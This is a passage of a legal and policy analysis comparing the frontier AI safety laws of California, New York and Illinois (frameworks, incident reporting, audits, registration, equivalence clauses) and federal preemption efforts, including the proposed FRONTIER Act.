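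### Whether the two states share a benchmark

Hochul described the law as building on California's framework and "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", in a statement quoted in GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*. The law firm Wiley's analysis on Mondaq reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, calling the act "another unique state standard".

Hochul's description fits the documents that developers publish. The definitions and required topics match, so a developer can publish one framework and one report per model for both states if it follows New York's wording. New York added the words "in detail" and replaced California's "approaches" with "handles", so a short statement that the company considers international standards might satisfy California but not New York.

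A developer that meets New York's reporting deadline likewise meets California's. Where the two laws differ, a company operating in both states must therefore usually follow New York's stricter rule, even though New York copied California's text.

The claim that the two laws match is weakest on administration. Only New York requires developers to register. A developer must also file incident reports and internal risk summaries with a different agency in each state, and it answers to both states' attorneys general. Failing to keep one commitment in its framework can violate both laws, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in each state.

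Copied wording can also produce different results because of the provisions around it. Each state's equivalence clause compares federal reporting standards with the state's own. If a federal agency set a ten-day deadline, California could accept it as stricter than its own 15 days, but New York would have difficulty calling it equivalent to its 72 hours. Developers could then use the federal standard in California but not in New York, even though the two clauses are almost the same.

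### How DIGIT could move away from California

DIGIT has already decided that a 24-hour emergency disclosure does not replace the ordinary incident report in New York, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Both acts leave this question open.

A developer that calls the police about a dangerous model must therefore still report to DIGIT. If California's Office of Emergency Services decided that the call was enough, the same wording would require two reports in New York and one in California.

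Timetables can diverge in the same way. New York's act requires summaries of internal risks every three months, unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule. In its guidance, the department now asks for them within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer that had chosen a different quarterly cycle for California would have to change it, prepare two sets of summaries or ask DIGIT for an exception.

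Formal rules could go further. Suppose DIGIT required every developer to submit a detailed analysis of an incident's causes 30 days after first reporting it. The RAISE Act names information gathered after an incident as a possible subject for new requirements, so DIGIT would have a good argument that it could do this. California's act gives its agencies no general power to adopt a matching rule, so the two states would then require different documents after the same incident.

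DIGIT cannot change the 72-hour deadline or the definition of a critical safety incident, because the legislature wrote both into the act. Developers could challenge a demanding new rule by arguing that the act only lets DIGIT "consider" additional requirements. DIGIT could answer that the preceding sentence of the act authorises it to adopt rules as needed. No court has decided between these readings.

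As of mid-November 2026, DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any regulations. The National Law Review guide, written after 17 November, relies on the statute and the department's guidance and cites no proposed or final rule. The office announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, only in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. It opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register.

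Other parts of the state government could also lead New York to diverge from California. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If the centre's reviewers repeatedly find frameworks too vague, their comments could define what "in detail" means before DIGIT writes a rule.

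In September, Hochul raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch" to isolate or shut down a model that acts out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). This larger change would probably need a new statute, since DIGIT's express powers concern reporting, publication and carrying out duties already in the act.

### Two readings of the compromise

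The main benefit for the technology industry was a common rule. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" and giving companies clearer expectations across state lines. Its president, Julie Samuels, had argued that if New York adopted a framework like California's, the two states would create a national standard without Congress. The common rule should save developers work, because they will have had a year's practice with California's law when New York's takes effect.

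The sponsors also claimed victory, but for a different reason. Bores argued that the negotiations had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. They were comparing New York's act with California's, and New York's is stronger on reporting deadlines, registration and rulemaking.

Before the compromise, Dayen wrote in *The American Prospect* that Hochul's draft was a "gutting" of the June bill. The compromise restored that bill's reporting deadline but not its deployment ban, test records or higher penalties. Lapowsky objected that a copy of California's law would be largely redundant, since the same companies already had to comply there. That was a fair criticism of Hochul's draft, although even a copy would have let a second attorney general sue. It applies less well to the final law, because DIGIT can demand information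 that California does not.

Critics also suspected that money had influenced Governor Hochul. Dayen reports that Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for her. Meanwhile, a political group backed by AI investors was running advertisements against Bores, a candidate for Congress. But Bores had also hosted a fundraiser for Hochul that raised $250,000, and her spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions. The timing shows that both sides sought influence, but it doesn't show that either side's money decided the result.

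Whether the sponsors made a good bargain depends largely on whether Hochul would have vetoed the June bill, which only she knows. A veto would have left New York with neither that bill's duties nor DIGIT. The final law dropped the ban on deploying dangerous models, which only the legislature can restore, but it gives the state a regulator that can ask developers for more information.

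## Illinois's SB 315, which copies both and adds audits

Legislators in California and New York removed independent audit requirements from their bills before passing them. Illinois's SB 315 copies most of both laws and requires the audits. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the act as modelled on the two earlier laws. It passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to a Capitol News Illinois story published by WTOP.

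### What Illinois took from each state

SB 315 takes its definitions and its list of ten framework topics from California almost unchanged. It also keeps California's softer wording, under which a developer describes how it "approaches" each topic, and omits New York's phrase "in detail". Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly copied even the findings at the start of California's SB 53 almost word for word.

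Illinois copied New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, its $3 million maximum penalty for repeat violations, and its registration system, including the ownership disclosures and fees. Developers must renew their registration every year in Illinois, compared with every two years in New York. Illinois did not copy New York's general rulemaking power. The act lets the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security design forms and reporting channels, but not add new duties as DIGIT might in New York.

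Illinois made some smaller changes of its own:

- Developers report incidents to the Attorney General as well as to the emergency agency, so the official who can sue learns of each reported incident directly.
- Large developers must publish the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format. The act does not define the term, so it is unclear whether an ordinary PDF would do.
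- An amendment to the state's Whistleblower Act protects any employee who reports a violation in good faith, in addition to the safety staff whom California's wording covers.
- Giving a third party a model mainly for research does not count as deploying it. California's exception mentions only development and evaluation, so the same early access for a university laboratory might require a transparency report in California but not in Illinois.
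- Cities and counties may not regulate frontier models at all. Davis Wright Tremaine describe this provision as reserving AI regulation to the state, but the act mentions only frontier models.

### Which duties begin in 2027 and which in 2028

Under the enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only two of the developers' duties start later. Published summaries differ on the timetable. The WTOP story gives 2028 for the whole law. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives 2027, with "many substantive compliance obligations" starting a year later, while the law firm Wilson Sonsini puts most provisions in 2027.

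- **1 January 2027:** transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, registration, whistleblower protections and the ban on misleading statements.
- **1 January 2028:** the frontier AI framework and the annual audit.
- **1 January 2029:** the emergency agency's first annual report on incidents.

Wilson Sonsini's count is therefore right, although the two postponed duties are probably the most demanding. A developer that first qualifies as large after the audit duty has begun gets 90 days before the duty applies to it. For example, if its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it qualifies on 1 January 2029 and the duty applies to it from 1 April.

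The later date for frameworks will make little practical difference, because California already requires them and New York will from January 2027. However, the Illinois Attorney General could argue that breaking a California framework in mid-2027 already carries a penalty in Illinois, because the act's penalty section covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and its definition of a framework is broad enough to include one written for California. The developer would have the better argument, since the duty to write and follow a framework does not start until 2028.

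Some summaries also give the wrong thresholds. The WTOP story puts the property damage in a catastrophic risk at $1 million, but the real figure is $1 billion. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says that Illinois's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries while New York's is 100, and that New York counts only models with more than $100 million in computing costs. Both New York figures come from the bill that the state passed in June 2025 and has since replaced. All three states now use the same thresholds.

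### What the auditor checks

Large frontier developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with section 10 of the act. That section contains the duties to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports, send the state summaries of internal risks and avoid misleading statements. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the act's obligations generally, but incident reporting, registration and whistleblower protection are in other sections. An auditor would examine the developer's incident-handling procedure, because the framework must describe one, but would not have to check whether a report reached the state within 72 hours.

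A developer might promise in its framework that outside testers will examine each new model for two weeks before release. The auditor would compare the testers' contracts and records with the release dates. If the testers had only nine days with one model, the auditor would have to decide whether this was a "material" deviation. If it was, the audit report would describe it, explain the developer's reasons and recommend any improvements. The auditor would not have to decide whether two weeks was long enough or whether the model was safe to release.

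The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework. It lists the people who worked on the audit, describes their methods and any conflicts of interest, and includes the lead auditor's signature.

Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect secrets, the developer may make them read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

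Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety. But no official approves auditors, and the developer chooses and pays its own, so a firm that hopes to keep a client will have some reason to be lenient. The act does not limit how many years the same firm can audit a developer or expressly stop a firm from auditing a framework it helped to write.

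### Who sees the full report

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. Either office can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The audit provisions therefore give no official a right to the unredacted report.

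The act exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from the state's Freedom of Information Act, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. The Attorney General might seek one during an investigation, for example. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. An unfavorable audit carries no penalty in itself, but it could help the Attorney General prove that the developer violated its own framework. Because the redacted report is public, the attorneys general of California and New York, which don't require audits, could also use it to seek penalties if the developer uses the same framework in all three states.

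The act requires developers to hire an auditor annually from January 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a developer that hires one late in 2028 might not publish a report until 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit beforehand to find problems before the law requires a published report.

### Where the three laws differ

| Point | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
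| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" them | Same wording as California |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
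| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| General power to write rules | No | Yes | No |
| What a federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to DIGIT | Any duty in the act that the federal rule matches |
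| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### A wider equivalence clause that is harder to use

California's equivalence clause lets a developer follow an approved federal rule in place of the state's incident-reporting rules. In Illinois, a developer that follows an approved federal rule counts as complying with "this Act", to the extent it meets the federal standard. The federal rule could therefore also replace Illinois's duties on frameworks, transparency reports and audits. It might not excuse a developer from duties the federal rule does not cover, such as paying Illinois's registration fee.

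Fewer federal rules could qualify, however. Like California, Illinois requires a federal rule's incident-reporting standards to be substantially equivalent to its own or stricter. The rule must also address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act and require independent audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois's. Morrison Foerster points out that neither California nor New York has the audit condition. If a federal rule meets every condition, Illinois's emergency agency "shall" designate it, whereas the regulators in the other two states may choose not to.

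If Congress required published frameworks, annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours, Illinois would probably have to accept the federal law. A developer that underwent the federal audit would then not need a separate one for Illinois. It would still have to publish its framework under state law in California and New York.

A small change to the federal law would undo this. If the law required the same audits but set a ten-day deadline for incident reports, it would fail Illinois's first condition, and the developer would still need an audit under Illinois law even if the federal audit was identical. A separate federal rule covering only audits would also fail, because each document must apparently meet all the conditions by itself.

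Voluntary federal guidance could qualify in California, but it would have difficulty in Illinois because the audit condition there covers a document that "requires" audits, and guidance does not normally impose requirements.

The clause also has two drafting problems. First, it requires federal audits to cover incident reporting, which Illinois's own audit leaves out, so a federal rule that copied the Illinois audit exactly might fail the Illinois test. Second, the clause is unclear about what happens if a federal rule later becomes weaker. In the New York State Senate's text, a developer's protection ends when the regulator revokes its approval. The Illinois text mentions only the developer's own withdrawal, and directs the agency to issue "updated guidance documents". A developer could argue that its old declaration still protects it, and the state could reply that the protection applies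 only while the federal rule remains designated. A legislature copying the clause should use New York's wording to avoid this dispute.

Illinois, like California, could lose information because its clause, unlike New York's, does not require developers to send the state copies of their federal reports. If a developer chose the federal standard, Illinois might not receive its audit reports either.

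### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills that set standards for AI auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates a state designation for independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for the designation. Working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise it.

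An early version of the bill gave civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a private body had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later version would have created a state commission to publish audit standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law includes neither the immunity nor the commission. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

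*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as carrying out a main recommendation of the governor's expert group, which had argued that outsiders must be able to check companies' safety claims. The law does this only partly, because a company with something to hide can decline to hire a verifier.

AB 1405 regulates auditors. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term covers any audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs to comply with state law. An earlier definition, recorded in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405*, covered only audits required by state statute, so it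 would probably have missed voluntary audits under SB 53.

Registered auditors must disclose which standards they apply, and the state can remove them for breaking the rules. Registration is not an endorsement, and the state does not have to test an auditor's skill before listing it.

### Whether one audit could serve several states

Only Illinois will require an audit of frontier developers in 2028. If California or another state adds one, it will matter whether a single audit can satisfy both states. The three laws share a list of framework topics, so an auditor could examine the same documents and interview the same staff for each state. Four other things would also have to match for one audit to be enough.

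California requires an audit team to have the necessary expertise collectively, while Illinois considers the firm's competence and its experience of engaging specialists. One firm could easily satisfy both. The independence rules are harder to satisfy together. California bars auditors from evaluating their own work, and bars individuals from auditing a company where they held a relevant job in the previous 12 months. Illinois has neither rule, but it prohibits any financial interest between the auditor and the developer. An auditor with a few of the developer's shares would be ineligible in Illinois, while in California its eligibility would depend on whether the holding could reasonably be expected to impair its independence.

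Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy California's independence rules for auditors. Illinois has no such provision, so an accounting firm would still need to prove its competence in frontier safety.

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and California refers to widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Neither law names a test of whether a developer has followed its framework. Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions from the same records, and a regulator would have little reason to accept an audit from another state without knowing which test the auditor had used.

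An audit limited to section 10 of the Illinois act would not show California whether a developer had reported its incidents on time, and it might not show New York whether the framework was detailed enough. A developer that wanted one audit for all three states would need to ask for a broader one than Illinois requires. California's rules would add a section on the audit's limitations, including any evidence the auditor could not see.

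**Confidentiality.** Illinois lets a developer stop auditors from copying or removing documents, but a registered auditor in California must keep the documentation behind its results for at least ten years. The developer would have to relax its restrictions enough for the auditor to comply. Illinois also specifically exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from disclosure under its public records law. The digest of California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists exemptions for incident reports, internal risk assessments and whistleblower reports, but not for audits. A developer might refuse to give California a full report unless another exemption protected it.

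SB 813 comes closest to recognising another state's audit. Where practicable, California's agency must accept audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements". But the provision applies only to the requirements of the section on designating verification organisations, so an Illinois audit would not prove compliance with SB 53. Illinois could use California's work more easily, because a firm that California had designated could cite its designation as evidence of competence, though Illinois would not have to accept it.

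California's registry might affect Illinois audits before California requires any audits of its own. An auditor reviewing a San Francisco developer's framework for Illinois would examine controls that the developer also needs under SB 53. From 2029, that overlap could make the work a covered audit and require the auditor to register. The auditor could argue that its client hired it only to check compliance with Illinois law, and that "state law" in a California statute means California's law. California's agency could use its power to write regulations to settle the point.

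### The objection that auditors would have to guess

TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed the audit requirement while the Illinois bill was in committee. According to WTOP, its representative Ninia Linero argued in May 2026 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear rules. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar case against AB 1405, calling the bill premature and warning that a registry without clear standards would produce audits of questionable quality, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal.

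The main answer to TechNet is that the Illinois audit is fairly narrow. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, said the audit examines whether a company is complying with its own safety framework. An auditor can check much of this from records, including whether the developer published its revised framework within 30 days and ran all the tests it had promised.

Even with this narrow scope, auditors must decide which deviations are material, whether compliance was "substantial" and whether internal controls work. A vague framework makes this harder, since it is hard to judge whether a company has taken "appropriate" precautions. TechNet is also right that Illinois has no certification for auditors and no detailed standard, and the act gives the emergency agency no power to write one.

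At the California hearing, the Transparency Coalition, which supports AB 1405, compared AI audits to the financial audits that businesses rely on. The comparison supports having independent auditors, but frontier auditors will have only the developer's framework and a short list of statutory duties to audit against, rather than the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors can use.

California's criteria could fill part of this gap, but they are due only on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and the auditor registry follows a year later. The first Illinois auditors will therefore have to develop their own methods. Each report must describe the methodology, so later auditors and regulators will be able to compare approaches if developers do not redact too much.

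Wisor raised the opposite concern, that a company could write a weak framework, follow it perfectly and pass the audit while releasing a dangerous model. He wants outside evaluators to judge a model's risks and whether it is ready for release. That would make audits more useful, but it would also require the kind of judgement TechNet objects to. Illinois started with compliance audits, which auditors can perform now but which reveal less about whether the models are safe.

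### Whether three states make a national standard

California, New York and Illinois have about 20 per cent of the US population, but lawmakers estimate that they make up roughly 40 per cent of the country's AI market, according to WTOP. Supporters therefore argue that the three laws together form a de facto national standard. WTOP does not explain how lawmakers reached the estimate. The figure could be very different depending on whether they counted where AI companies have their headquarters or where their customers live.

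Market share matters mainly because it makes leaving expensive. A developer might withhold a model from one small state to escape its rules, but few would give up 40 per cent of their domestic sales. Losing even 20 per cent would probably be enough to deter them.

The claim is most convincing for published documents. A developer has no reason to write a separate framework for Texas, and anyone there can read the one it has posted for California. People in Texas will also be able to read Illinois's audit summaries. California's law could have achieved much of this alone. New York and Illinois have added requirements for more detailed frameworks, faster reporting and audits, which developers will probably build into their nationwide procedures.

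It is much weaker when it comes to government powers. Texas has no right to receive the confidential incident reports that developers file in the three states, and its attorney general cannot enforce their laws. The shared standard also does not guarantee Texans any particular level of safety.

The three states have not fully agreed on a standard. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common regulatory model emerging, which fits the definitions and framework topics, while Levi and colleagues see a growing patchwork, which fits the registrations, deadlines and audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. At a state Senate hearing in April, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said that aligned state laws could help create a "de facto national direction of travel". Her more cautious phrase is closer to the truth, because each legislature can still amend its own law and Congress could override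 all three.

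## Federal attempts to block, replace or build on the state laws

In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once managed technology sales at Google, tried to bring California's approach to Utah with HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and placed the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. The main addition to California's model was that large developers would have needed a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access.

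On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and viewed it as "an unfixable bill". The letter had no legal force. A House committee approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. By then he will be a senator, because in June he beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent. Republican voters evidently did not reject him for defying the White House, though they may have had other reasons to choose him.

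Other states also considered AI bills in 2026:

- **Illinois** enacted SB 315 in July.
- **Michigan** (H.B. 4668) and **Massachusetts** (S. 2630) had similar bills at earlier stages when CSIS surveyed them in June. No report of their passage has appeared since.
- **Connecticut** enacted SB 5, a broad AI law that is only loosely comparable. Governor Ned Lamont signed it after the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked him for a veto.

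### What the president and federal agencies can do without Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from BEAD, a federal broadband grant programme.

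An executive order binds federal officials but does not change state law. The task force can sue a state, but it must persuade a judge that the state's law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Developers must follow the state law until a judge agrees. The funding condition does not depend on a court ruling about the AI law itself. A state can keep its law and give up the money, so the threat should matter most to states that expect large grants.

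The White House followed in March 2026 with a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the White House urged Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability and to avoid creating a new rulemaking agency. The framework changes nothing until Congress legislates.

On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

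EPIC is right that a policy statement cannot override state law, because it only explains how an agency reads existing law. A binding federal regulation can, if Congress has given the agency that power. Even if a court accepted the FTC's theory, it would be hard to argue that SB 53 conflicts with a federal ban on deception, because SB 53 makes developers publish their own practices and penalises false statements about them.

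Colorado's AI Act is the main test so far, although it regulated companies' use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending and was not a frontier law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, but in May Colorado replaced it with a milder, notice-based act before any court had ruled. This suggests that a lawsuit can help weaken a state law without a judgment, although Colorado may have had its own reasons for the rewrite.

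As of early December 2026, press accounts mention no lawsuit against the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. Frontier developers would be the natural plaintiffs, and two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly supported the Illinois law.

### From a ten-year moratorium to a three-year freeze

Congress has much clearer power to override state law, and Republicans tried to use it twice in 2025. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the moratorium, later called it a "messaging amendment" and said he was "flabbergasted" that it had passed the House, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte*. In November, House Republicans planned to add a ban on state AI regulation to the annual defence bill, as Common Dreams' *Trump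 Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reports. That attempt failed too. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected that these plans would remove state safeguards without replacing them with federal ones.

The next attempt, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed federal rules to replace the state laws. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and undergo audits twice a year. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models.

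Accounts of the draft differ on how it would affect the existing frontier laws. Trahan's office said publicly that the draft would "federalize" them, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the preemption language could displace all three. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not override Illinois's law or similar ones.

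The way the draft divided state laws may explain some of the confusion. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), it preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models but preserved state authority over activities at or after deployment. The frontier laws regulate both development and deployment, so California might have lost its rules on how developers manage risks during training but kept its requirement for a transparency report, which is due at deployment.

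Two software industry groups supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, criticised its preemption. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would "weaponize" the freeze in court. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance.

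The sponsors then split the draft. Eleven bills on subjects such as research and education cleared the House Science Committee in July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules for frontier developers became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

### Which companies the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, adopts the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and their definition of catastrophic risk, with small changes, but differs on company size. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

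A software company with $600 million in annual revenue and $400 million in AI spending over three years, including the training of one frontier model, would count as large in all three states but not under the federal bill. A research laboratory that spent $2 billion on AI and took in $60 million over the same period would be large under the federal bill but have only the lighter duties in the states. The federal test looks better suited to the risk, since a company's AI spending is a better guide than its sales to the models it can build. But the software company would lose its state duties to publish a framework and undergo audits, and no federal duties would replace them.

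### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

The federal bill would require large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The states let a developer choose how demanding its framework is, but under the bill a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements. The Under Secretary would also license auditors and receive incident reports. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates this office. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue three sets of regulations, apparently starting with no staff.

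The bill has two kinds of outside check. Every large developer would hire an independent auditor each year to see whether it had followed its framework. This part repeats much of Illinois's audit section almost word for word.

Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, and report at least every six months. The bill defines "acceptable" mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore fail even if it had kept every promise in its framework, which addresses the complaint that a weak framework would pass an Illinois audit. But the test is so vague that two competent IVOs could weigh a model's medical benefits against a small chance of a pandemic and reach opposite conclusions.

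The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having a reasonable belief that one had occurred, as in New York and Illinois. It defines these incidents more broadly than the states do. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that three of the definition's four categories require no actual harm. One is simply "loss of control" of a frontier model. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face, though the bill does not define loss of control either.

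Enforcement would be stronger as well. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that ignored a duty for 30 days could owe $30 million. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that none of the three state laws gives an official. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days. Renewing an order would require new findings.

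The bill is weaker than the state laws in some respects. Its ban on false statements covers only transparency reports and only statements the developer knows are false, while California's also covers other claims about catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. The June draft included whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

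### The ceiling in section 9(b)

Section 9(b) bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Unlike the June draft's freeze, this ban does not expire.

The bill does not define "new". If the word covers only obligations that states create after the federal law passes, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would survive. If it covers any obligation beyond the federal ones, states could keep only the duties that match. The sponsors seem to want to displace more than either reading would allow. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), which accompanied the bill in July, names the three state laws as the clause's targets. A judge might give more weight to the word in the statute than to the sponsors'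 summary, so Congress should either delete "new" or name the laws it means to displace.

The ban also reaches further than the federal duties, because it protects anyone who builds an AI model of any size. Section 9(b) would stop a state from requiring safety plans from companies that train small, specialised models for designing viruses, even though such models may fall far below 10^26 operations and so escape the federal rules. Newsom gave this danger as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. The Under Secretary could not extend the federal rules to these models, because the bill lets that official raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them.

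The timing also leaves a gap, because the ban would take effect immediately while developers would have a year to publish federal frameworks and hire auditors. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the reporting system. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements are ready, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. This amendment would be simple, and it is hard to see what a developer could legitimately lose by it.

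States would keep several powers:

- They could enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on such laws, so it could probably continue.
- They could protect minors, which might save the child protection plan in Utah's HB 286 but not its safety plan or incident reports.
- They could set rules for the AI systems they buy. California might demand an audit from its own suppliers even if it could not demand one from every developer.
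- They could probably still protect whistleblowers, since a ban on retaliation falls outside the three areas.

A state attorney general could also opt in to receive confidential incident reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules. This option would be open even to states without a frontier law, such as Texas. The US Attorney General would have priority, however, and could halt a state's case by suing over the same violations.

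### Trahan's November outline

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that replaces the ceiling with what she calls "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones in force. She has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the revision would also widen incident reporting and make developers disclose and audit any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

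| Point | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws that give way | Those that specifically regulate model development | Those that impose "new substantive obligations" in three areas | Those less protective than the federal law |
| How long | Three years, unless Congress renews it | No time limit | Not yet published |
| Main size test | $500 million in annual revenue | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Not yet published |
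| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Not yet published |
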